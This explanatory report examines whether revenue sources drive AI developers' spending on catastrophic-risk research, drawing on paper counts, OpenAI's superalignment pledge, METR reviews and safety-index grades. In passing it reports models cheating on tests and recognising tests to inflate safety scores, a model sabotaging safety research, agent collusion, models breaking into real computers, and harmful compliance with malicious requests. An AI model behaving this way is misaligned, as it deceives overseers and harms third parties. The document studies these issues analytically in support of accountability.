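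They also have little reason to complain when an agent harms someone else on their behalf. Anthropic's summer 2026 simulations of models from six developers distinguish between a model pursuing its own motives and "harmful compliance", where it does something harmful because the user asked. In Anthropic's comparison, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security work more often than any other model, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Legitimate customers pay for that help and may never notice that the model refuses fewer malicious requests.

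*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) helps separate the safety work that the market will fund from the rest. It compared dozens of models' general ability with their scores on various safety benchmarks, and many of the benchmarks closely tracked general ability. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of about 0.8 with it. Customers already pay for general ability, so they would fund improvement on these benchmarks without anyone asking for safety. A developer could also present this ordinary progress as progress on safety, which is what the title means. On other measures, such as knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models did worse. The paper recommends concentrating on safety problems that greater ability doesn't solve.

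The newer results complicate that advice. Fable 5 was more capable than earlier models when Compagna reported its record cheating, so test-cheating didn't simply decline as models improved. Models have also become better at recognising tests, which could now be enough to raise a safety score. That rise would look like the progress Ren and colleagues wanted, even if the model behaved no better in use.

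A large customer could check for this by giving an agent similar jobs with and without peralice's extra line. About 30 jobs of each kind would usually reveal a gap as large as the one between 34% and 7%. If the agent misbehaved in 0.1% of jobs without the line and 0.01% of jobs with it, the customer would need more than 10,000 of each. Even a very large trial might not reveal a gap if the agent recognised the jobs without the line as tests.

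## How much of the spending reaches catastrophic-risk research

Businesses will pay for agents that don't cheat on their work, and some of that money funds alignment research. They have little reason to pay for research on dangers that no customer has experienced. A developer may still fund that research because its leaders care about the danger, or because a disaster could ruin the company. Outsiders have tried to measure how much developers invest in it by counting papers, staff and computing power, but each method misses something important.

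### Three routes from revenue to research

| Route | Why the developer pays | Evidence it should leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared methods | The research also improves products | Work concentrates on topics with commercial uses and grows with sales |
| Leaders' choice | Leaders decide to spend profits or investors' money on it | Some work has no commercial use, and it may shrink when those leaders go |
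| Fear of ruin | A disaster could destroy the business | Spending rises after near misses and favours dangers that people could trace to the company |

Training on human ratings is the best-known method that serves both safety and commercial goals. Fortune argues that much of Anthropic's work on alignment and interpretability overlaps with what businesses want. A developer that did only this overlapping work would study how to make agents follow instructions, but it probably wouldn't study problems that only much more capable models could cause until those models were on sale.

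Anthropic's leaders could easily afford to spend more on catastrophic-risk research. Mowshowitz notes that the company has spent little of the $141 billion it raised. One percent of its cash would be about $1.3 billion. The founders also hold a special class of shares that should keep them in control long after the company goes public, so outside shareholders would find it hard to block the spending.

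In October 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, listed safety decisions that had cost the company money. The list, summarised in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), includes strict biological filters, the delayed release of Mythos, support for a California safety law, a refusal to sell to Chinese companies, and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up revenue. But their effects were mostly lost sales and political trouble, which are weak evidence about the size of the research budget.

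Amodei was replying to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had pointed to Anthropic's heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research. Calvin had also pointed to its decision to drop a promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Amodei called the computing ordinary business and said the company needed the flexibility. Benton (2026), who left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, which reviews the company's risk assessments, is less confident that good intentions are enough. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, he argues that competition pushes every leading developer to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He gives no spending figures.

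The risk of its own ruin could also justify a large safety budget for a company. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its S-1 that its models perform a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that misaligned models could undermine that work. But this motive justifies spending only up to what the company itself could lose, no matter how much harm others would suffer.

### Counting papers

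Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites by hand and used a program to search a large collection of research for papers with a relevant title and a first author who worked at one of the three companies. They found 80 papers and put each in the category that fitted it best.

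| Research area | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Reliable behaviour on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Building misaligned models in order to study them | 1 |
| Safety among several interacting AI systems | 0 |
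| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 |

The two largest areas account for 50 of the 80 papers. Some of this work seems to serve both safety and business goals, since human feedback makes chatbots more helpful and interpretability may help companies explain their models' decisions to regulators. But the largest area also includes research on how people could supervise AI systems far more capable than themselves, which had no obvious buyer at the time.

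Delaney and colleagues also asked how much each kind of research benefits companies through reputation, regulatory compliance, or more useful products. They expected these incentives to grow little for three neglected areas: studying deliberately misaligned models, safety among several AI systems, and safety by design. Anthropic has since published work in the first two. In 2025 it studied a model that had learned to cheat and then sabotaged safety research, and in 2026 it reported on collusion among groups of agents.

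Delaney and colleagues left leaders' values out of their analysis because they couldn't tell how those values would affect a company's choice of research. Anthropic's study of sabotage is therefore some evidence that its leaders fund research beyond what the market rewards. Anthropic's work on groups of agents is weaker evidence, because businesses now buy teams of agents and want them to cooperate.

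*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is a larger count that uses a much broader definition of safety. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six US universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. A language model helped classify which papers concerned safety or reliability. These made up 18% of the companies' papers (383 of 2,157) and 13% of the universities' (795 of 6,104). When credit for a paper is split among its authors' institutions, the shares are 16% and 12%.

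The count is incomplete because Strauss and colleagues didn't search Meta's website and 92 papers had no abstract for the model to read. Their search also missed the citations, about 13,000 of them, of OpenAI's best-known paper on training from human feedback. Comparing companies by number of papers would be even less reliable. After the adjustment for shared authorship, Google and DeepMind together had 969 papers on generative AI, against 64 for OpenAI and 62 for Anthropic. Google's total fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, perhaps because the company had become more secretive, so a fall in safety papers wouldn't prove a fall in safety research.

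Strauss and colleagues think companies publish too much on alignment and pre-release testing, and too little on harm from products in use. Only about 4% of the companies' papers dealt with subjects on the researchers' high-risk list, such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. After the authorship adjustment, 24 of those papers concerned accuracy, the subject customers complain about most, and six concerned behaviour such as sycophancy and persuasion. None covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

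They blame both commercial incentives and researchers' belief in existential risk. On this view, catastrophic-risk research already gets a generous share of companies' attention. The papers are poor evidence for that, because a team that closes scam accounts or improves a crisis filter seldom publishes its work. Alignment researchers often come from universities and want to publish, so a count of papers will overstate their share of the budget.

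Papers also vary widely in cost. Suppose a developer publishes 100 papers that cost $1 million each, 18 of them on safety, and spends another $5 billion on models it doesn't describe in any paper. Safety would then make up 18% of the papers but about 0.35% of the research spending.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the work 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years. A share of computing power is a better measure of spending than a number of papers, since computing is probably the largest cost of training and testing models, but the promise doesn't show how much OpenAI actually spent.

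Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that OpenAI never kept the promise. The team received its computing power through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. When researchers asked for more chips between reviews, managers routinely refused, even though the team's total never came close to 20%. The sources were anonymous, partly because some feared losing their shares in the company, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

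The wording left plenty of room. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether the team would get 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for the first three years and most of the total in the fourth. It also fixed the promise to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. Suppose that was 100 units a year, the team received 5 units a year, and OpenAI's total tripled annually:

| Year | OpenAI's total | Team's 5 units as a share |
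| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 5% |
| 2 | 300 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.2% |

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise in this form, the team would have ended with a tiny share of the company's computing.

The two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled for computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. By August, eight more researchers had left, including the cofounder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024).

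A New Yorker investigation later reported that the team received about 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware. Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, says in its summary of the investigation that OpenAI has closed most of its safety teams. When the New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative seemed not to recognise the description.

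Closing a team doesn't necessarily end its work. In 2024 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company would put more weight on testing the models it was developing and less on theories about controlling future ones. If the 25 researchers did similar work in other departments, a count of dedicated safety staff would have fallen to zero while the effort stayed the same. Such a count could also overstate the effort, if a company moved the people who run its spam filters into a department called "AI safety".

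The episode suggests that research with no immediate commercial use depends heavily on a few people. Kahn's sources thought Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to get it more computing power, and most said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when he voted to fire Altman, who then returned. One said the shortage had existed from the start. Competition for chips and a quarrel among executives may both have contributed, so the story doesn't establish that commercial pressure alone ended the team.

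### Grants and company accounts

Donations are easier to trace than internal research if the donor names the recipient and the amount. They can also fund outsiders, who have less reason to protect the company. Anthropic's 5% stock gift would be worth $5 billion for every $100 billion of the company's value. If a tenth of that went to research on catastrophic risk, that $500 million could be more than many developers spend on it themselves. But a public benefit fund can support many other causes, and the gift counts as research spending only once someone spends the money on research.

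A company's grants are also a poor measure of its internal work. An outside laboratory can study a released model but may not have access to the training process or an unreleased model. A developer could therefore fund outside research generously and still neglect the experiments that only its own staff can run.

Company accounts, by contrast, cover nearly all the money, but the published breakdowns of Anthropic's finances don't separate safety research from other spending. They show only that the company could have afforded to spend more on it.

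### METR's reviews as a test of adequacy

Another approach is to judge the research by whether it has made the models demonstrably safe, whatever it cost. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Its reasons included that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit some kinds of harm. Anthropic claimed only that safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from the worst kind of hidden misalignment.

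In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mostly because of what the models couldn't yet do. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't sure Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

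Commercial progress makes models more capable, which removes the protection that limited ability provides. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model could cause a catastrophe, a 10% chance that it would try if it could, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. The overall risk is 0.05%. If a more capable model raises the first figure to 50% and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 2.5%. Alignment training and safeguards together would have to become 50 times as effective to return the risk to 0.05%.

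Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A poor result does not prove that Anthropic spent too little. Researchers may not yet know how to show that a model has no hidden aims. If so, doubling the budget might not help much for several years.

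METR's other reviews make it less likely that this was an isolated disagreement. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR already based its agreement with Anthropic partly on the limited abilities of older models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covered the risk that models could carry out research by themselves. METR agreed that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 but thought Anthropic's report hadn't provided enough evidence to establish it, so METR relied partly on its own tests.

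By November 2026 the margin looked smaller. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still judged the catastrophic risk low, but found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen extensive private data for this work, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That motive is reasonable, but it means competition also limits how well the public can judge whether safety research is keeping up.

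### Who would have paid for three projects

Another test is to take a particular project and ask whether anyone would have funded it without worrying about catastrophe.

| Project | Who would have paid anyway | Likeliest route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's search for unauthorised hacking | Anthropic, to protect its sales and avoid lawsuits | Fear of losses, including ordinary ones |
| Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers | Perhaps Anthropic, but for a weaker version | Leaders' choice and fear of ruin |
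| OpenAI's experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one | Almost nobody in 2023 | Leaders' choice |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases where its models had broken into real computers. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The wider search found no other incident as serious.

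Reading all the flagged transcripts with Opus 5.5 would cost about $740,000 at its price of $4 per million tokens, if the average transcript contained 20,000 tokens. A company that sells agents to banks would pay that just to find out whom its models had attacked. The search also produced knowledge about misaligned behaviour, so it counts partly as catastrophic-risk research, but such a company would probably have funded it even without concern about catastrophe.

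The biological classifiers, by contrast, do little for customers and block some customers' legitimate work. Even if Anthropic did not fear a catastrophe, it would want to avoid a lawsuit from someone poisoned with its model's help, but a cheaper and less intrusive filter might be enough for that. Amodei says the company chose strong safeguards after worrying results in its own trials and possible attempts at misuse.

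Paying for a safeguard doesn't ensure that it covers everyone. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the bioweapon classifiers didn't run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. A budget would have shown the cost of the classifiers throughout those eleven months, but not the gap in their coverage.

In December 2023, the superalignment team published its experiment, which used a less powerful model to supervise a more powerful one as a small-scale version of people supervising systems more intelligent than themselves. At the time, customers could usually judge a chatbot's answer without such help. Businesses now give agents jobs too long for anyone to check, and some might pay for a tool based on the same idea. Research that depends on leaders' convictions in one year can become a product feature a few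 years later, so it is hard to classify a project permanently.

### The range the evidence allows

The useful figures range from the 1–2% of computing power that one OpenAI team reportedly received in 2023–24 to the 18% of companies' papers that dealt with safety or reliability. Anthropic reportedly spent $9.7 billion on developing future models in the first half of 2026, a doubtful figure but the best available. At that rate, 1% of a year's spending would be about $190 million and 18% about $3.5 billion.

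Neither figure is a firm limit. OpenAI had other people working on dangerous abilities, so its whole effort was probably larger than one team's share. But developers' computing power has grown quickly since then, and safety research could have grown more slowly. The 18% includes work on everyday errors and ignores costs, so it very likely overstates the share of spending on catastrophic risk. A few percent of computing power seems a more plausible guess than a fifth. The share of researchers' time could be much higher, because a small experiment may need as many people as a large one.

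The share also depends on which projects count as catastrophic-risk research. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on what it calls safety, of which $600 million goes to content filters and abuse teams, $300 million to agent monitoring and interpretability work that customers also value, and $100 million to research that no customer would fund. The share is 40% if the monitoring and interpretability work counts, and 10% if it doesn't. The company could report both figures each year, along with the computing power used, without revealing to rivals how the research works.

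## Whether customer base explains the differences between developers

Developers don't publish their budgets for catastrophic-risk research, so comparisons have to rely on what they disclose and how they behave. The broadest recent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Among the big American developers, the one that depends most on business customers gets the best grade, and the one that depends most on advertising gets one of the worst. But these companies also differ in their founders, their leaders' beliefs, their size and the laws that apply to them.

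### How reviewers grade the companies

The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from their own publications, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey. It grouped the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades into an overall score on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

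A grade doesn't measure spending. A company improves its grade by publishing the standing instructions it gives its model, which costs almost nothing. Spending $500 million to protect its models from theft might not change the grade, because companies rarely disclose such work and the institute left it out. Returning the survey is also an indicator, and this was the first time xAI failed to return it. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

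Few of the indicators behind the Future of Life Institute's (2026) grades cover what business customers ask for. A bank wants a system with high uptime that makes few errors in the bank's work, while the reviewers looked at whistleblowing policies, voluntary codes and plans for controlling systems more capable than people. If a developer doubled its spending on reliability for banks, its grade might hardly change. The institute publishes the grades to create reputational pressure, arguing that competition may reward profit over safety.

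### Six developers side by side

The existential safety grade relates most closely to catastrophic-risk research. It covers a company's strategy for extreme risks, its monitoring of models it uses internally, its published research and its support for outside researchers. The current harms grade covers safety benchmarks, privacy, major incidents and military use.

| Developer | Main source of revenue | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade and score, summer 2026 | Existential safety | Current harms |
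| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Businesses, about 80% | C+ | C+ (2.66) | D+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Consumers, with about 40% from businesses in April 2026 | C+ | C (2.28) | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Mostly advertising, plus a large cloud business (all of Google) | C | C (2.01) | D | C |
| Meta | Almost all advertising | D | D+ (1.32) | F | D- |
| xAI | No published split; part of SpaceX | D | F (0.65) | F | F |
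| Microsoft | Mostly sales to organisations | Not graded | Not graded | – | – |

Among the four developers with both a grade and a known revenue mix, those that earn a larger share of their revenue from businesses have higher grades. Microsoft would be a useful test of whether customer base explains this pattern, because it sells mostly to organisations but has a very different history from Anthropic's.

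The pattern is weaker for catastrophic risk. Anthropic and OpenAI both get a D+ for existential safety, despite their different customers. Anthropic's widest lead over OpenAI is in governance, where it gets a B and OpenAI gets a C. That grade depends partly on a company's legal structure, and Anthropic became a public benefit corporation before it had a product to sell.

### Other explanations for the same order

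If revenue had no connection with safety, four companies would still rank in the same order on both by chance one time in 24. The match is weaker evidence than those odds imply, because a researcher could have tried other traits besides revenue. With five unrelated traits to choose from, the chance that at least one would match the safety order by luck is about 19%.

Two of the other graded companies also sell mainly to organisations. Alibaba Cloud, which rents computing power to businesses, scored 0.87. Mistral, a French developer that sells mostly to companies and governments, came last with 0.33. Together with Anthropic they average 1.29, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta average 1.87. These scores show that having business customers isn't enough for a good grade. They don't show that it makes a developer careless, because Chinese and European companies face different laws and have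 different disclosure habits.

Law alone doesn't explain the ranking either, since the European Union has some of the strictest AI rules and its leading developer came last. But the institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Company size doesn't explain the ranking, because Google and Meta are far larger than Anthropic but ranked below it.

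Leaders' beliefs match the ranking fairly well. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which took the top three places, all signed a 2023 statement that treated extinction from AI as a risk on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. The reviewers found that Mistral's leaders play down such risks. xAI is an exception. Elon Musk has warned about dangerous AI for years, yet the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at his company.

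Developers have made some of the same changes whatever their revenue model. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development. Some of them made a pause conditional on what competitors do, which suggests that rivalry between developers mattered more to this change than the kind of customer. The same four companies relaxed their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. Defence ministries are customers, so that change may be a response to demand, but businesses, subscribers and advertisers evidently didn't prevent it.

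### Careful developers may attract cautious customers

According to Rijo, Anthropic says in its S-1 that businesses choose Claude partly because it is built to follow written rules about safety and honesty. If that is true, some of the link between customers and safety exists because safety attracts business customers, rather than because those customers lead developers to spend more on it.

Suppose 100 businesses, 40 of them cautious, are choosing between two developers. The more careful developer wins 30 of the cautious businesses and 20 of the others. Cautious businesses now make up 60% of its customers and 20% of its rival's, although neither developer has changed anything in response to its customers. Someone who saw only these percentages might conclude that cautious customers had made the first developer careful.

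Something similar happened with consumers in early 2026. In February, Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials that mocked OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT, and later that month it refused the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI took over the Pentagon work in a deal worth up to $200 million. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude rose from 42nd in Apple's App Store before the commercials to first over the weekend ending 1 March.

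The surge also brought in money. Claude's paid subscriptions more than doubled in 2026, according to an analysis of card payments by about 28 million US consumers that the Free Press Journal describes. The newspaper calls the Pentagon dispute a bigger cause than the commercials. About 830,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month for a year would bring in as much as the full value of the lost contract.

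These customers weren't necessarily motivated by safety. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) found that some people leaving ChatGPT cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group that supports Donald Trump. A developer can gain subscribers by taking a popular side in a political dispute, but most of its safety research would not attract subscribers.

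### What happened when the revenue mix changed

Comparing a company with its own past removes some of these difficulties, because its founders and legal structure stay roughly the same. If customers drive safety spending, safety staff, policies or releases should change when the paying customers change.

| Change in revenue | When | Later change in safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI starts selling ads | 9 February 2026 | New reviews of ads, then looser limits on where ads appear; no visible change in research or staff |
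| OpenAI drops Sora, its video app | By mid-April 2026 | No sign that the savings went to safety |
| OpenAI's business sales double | July to September 2026 | New privacy-preserving monitoring for businesses, previewed in August; no visible change in catastrophic-risk research |
| Claude's paid subscriptions more than double | From January 2026 | None visible |

Advertising is the weakest of these tests, because ads brought in only about 2.5% of OpenAI's revenue in late August. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ in December 2025 to a C in July 2026, and ads started in between, but the fall may have been tiny, since OpenAI scored 2.28 and a C+ begins at 2.3. Ads also may not have caused it. The institute had added indicators for major incidents and military use since the winter edition, and OpenAI faced lawsuits over suicides and had just signed its Pentagon deal.

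Outsiders might not know if OpenAI cut its safety staff after showing its first ad in February. The damage they know about came before that. OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team almost two years before the first ad and released the most sycophantic version of GPT-4o ten months before it. Hopes of future ad revenue could have influenced those decisions, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

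### OpenAI's turn towards businesses

The shift towards business customers is a larger change. Businesses provided about 20% of OpenAI's revenue in 2024, according to O'Brien. Finance chief Sarah Friar puts business and consumer revenue at about half each in the third quarter of 2026, after business revenue doubled in three months and consumer revenue grew by 20% (孙, 2026, *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*). If each half was $5 billion, those growth rates imply that business revenue in the second quarter was $2.5 billion out of about $6.7 billion, or 38%, close to the 40% that Friar had given in April.

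OpenAI was responding to competition from Anthropic. Axios' *The AI spending flip* uses data from Ramp, which handles companies' payments, on businesses buying AI tools for the first time. In early December 2025, Anthropic received 40% of what these businesses spent on it and OpenAI. A few months later its share was more than 73%, and OpenAI was reportedly considering a tighter focus on businesses.

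Sora was one of the consumer products OpenAI gave up. Friar told O'Brien that the company needed to make sure its next model, which was meant for professional work, had enough computing power. Closing the video app may still have made people safer by removing a tool for making fake videos. It would also have removed the need for staff to moderate those videos, so safety spending could fall along with harm.

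In March 2026, OpenAI decided to buy the agent-testing firm Promptfoo and to shelve erotic conversations. Both decisions make sense for a company that wants to sell to banks. The Promptfoo purchase is better evidence that business customers influence OpenAI, because the known objections to erotic content didn't come from them.

The privacy-preserving monitoring that OpenAI previewed in August also met a demand from businesses. So OpenAI's shift toward business customers was followed by more of the safety work that those customers want. Its catastrophic-risk research did not increase and may have declined slightly. The business share of its revenue doubled between 2024 and April 2026, and it lost its superalignment team during that period. OpenAI paused some training over safety concerns in August, but no public evidence connects the pause with customers.

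The institute stopped collecting evidence a month before OpenAI's business sales doubled, so its next edition could be a slightly better test. If having business customers improves the practices the institute grades, OpenAI's grades should rise toward Anthropic's, since Anthropic's customer mix has changed much less. A narrower gap would still be weak evidence, because new laws or lawsuits could affect one company more than the other.

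### Anthropic's growth among consumers

A large consumer business might give Anthropic some of OpenAI's problems, such as pressure to keep people coming back. There is no visible sign of this so far. Claude still has no ads, and the public record shows no move by Anthropic to weaken consumer protections or reassign safety staff after subscriptions grew.

Subscription growth may have been too small relative to the rest of the business to have an effect. According to Rijo, Anthropic's total revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second, so subscriptions could double without becoming a larger share of it. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast that 5.4% of US internet users will use Claude in 2026, against 36.6% for ChatGPT. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, but so did rivals whose customer base had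 not changed in a comparable way.

A developer's grade can also change while its customer base stays the same. The winter edition ranked xAI fourth and Meta sixth (Fortune, 2025). By summer, Meta had risen to fourth and xAI had fallen to seventh. Meta still relied on advertising revenue, but it had published a more detailed safety framework and offered rewards for finding flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe.

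### Customers' demands and founders' choices

The strongest argument that revenue matters compares OpenAI and Anthropic, which once had much in common. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with a mission to make AI benefit humanity, and Anthropic's founters came from its staff. ChatGPT then brought OpenAI hundreds of millions of consumers, whose ratings and return visits helped shape its models. OpenAI hired clinicians and built a system to predict users' ages, while Anthropic, which had far fewer consumers, concentrated on agents and on safeguards that banks would accept.

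A company's revenue sources can also determine which beliefs it can act on. Anthropic could refuse a $200 million contract partly because businesses were paying it billions. A developer that depended on the Pentagon for half its income might have given in even if its leaders were equally principled.

The opposing case is that Anthropic's commitment to safety came before its customers. Contrary Research reports that Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT was released, and that 14 other researchers eventually joined him at Anthropic. The founders believed that more computing power alone wouldn't give models good values. Anthropic already had a safety mission and a legal structure to support it by the time it made its first sales, which came to $41 million in 2023. The founders also chose the company's early focus on businesses, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO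 storylines to watch* credits for its lead.

Anthropic's founders have kept unusual power to make such decisions. The company says in its S-1 that they will control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake will elect most of the board. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust is much of a safeguard, because it looks to him like a body for good corporate governance and because the founders and employees can together overrule it. He also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Even founders with firm control may therefore feel that they can't slow down.

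Anthropic committed to research on catastrophic risk before it had customers, so its founders are the more likely explanation for that commitment. This timing doesn't explain why the commitment has lasted. Customers' influence is easier to see in product safety and reliability, where OpenAI added tools for businesses as it began to depend on business customers.
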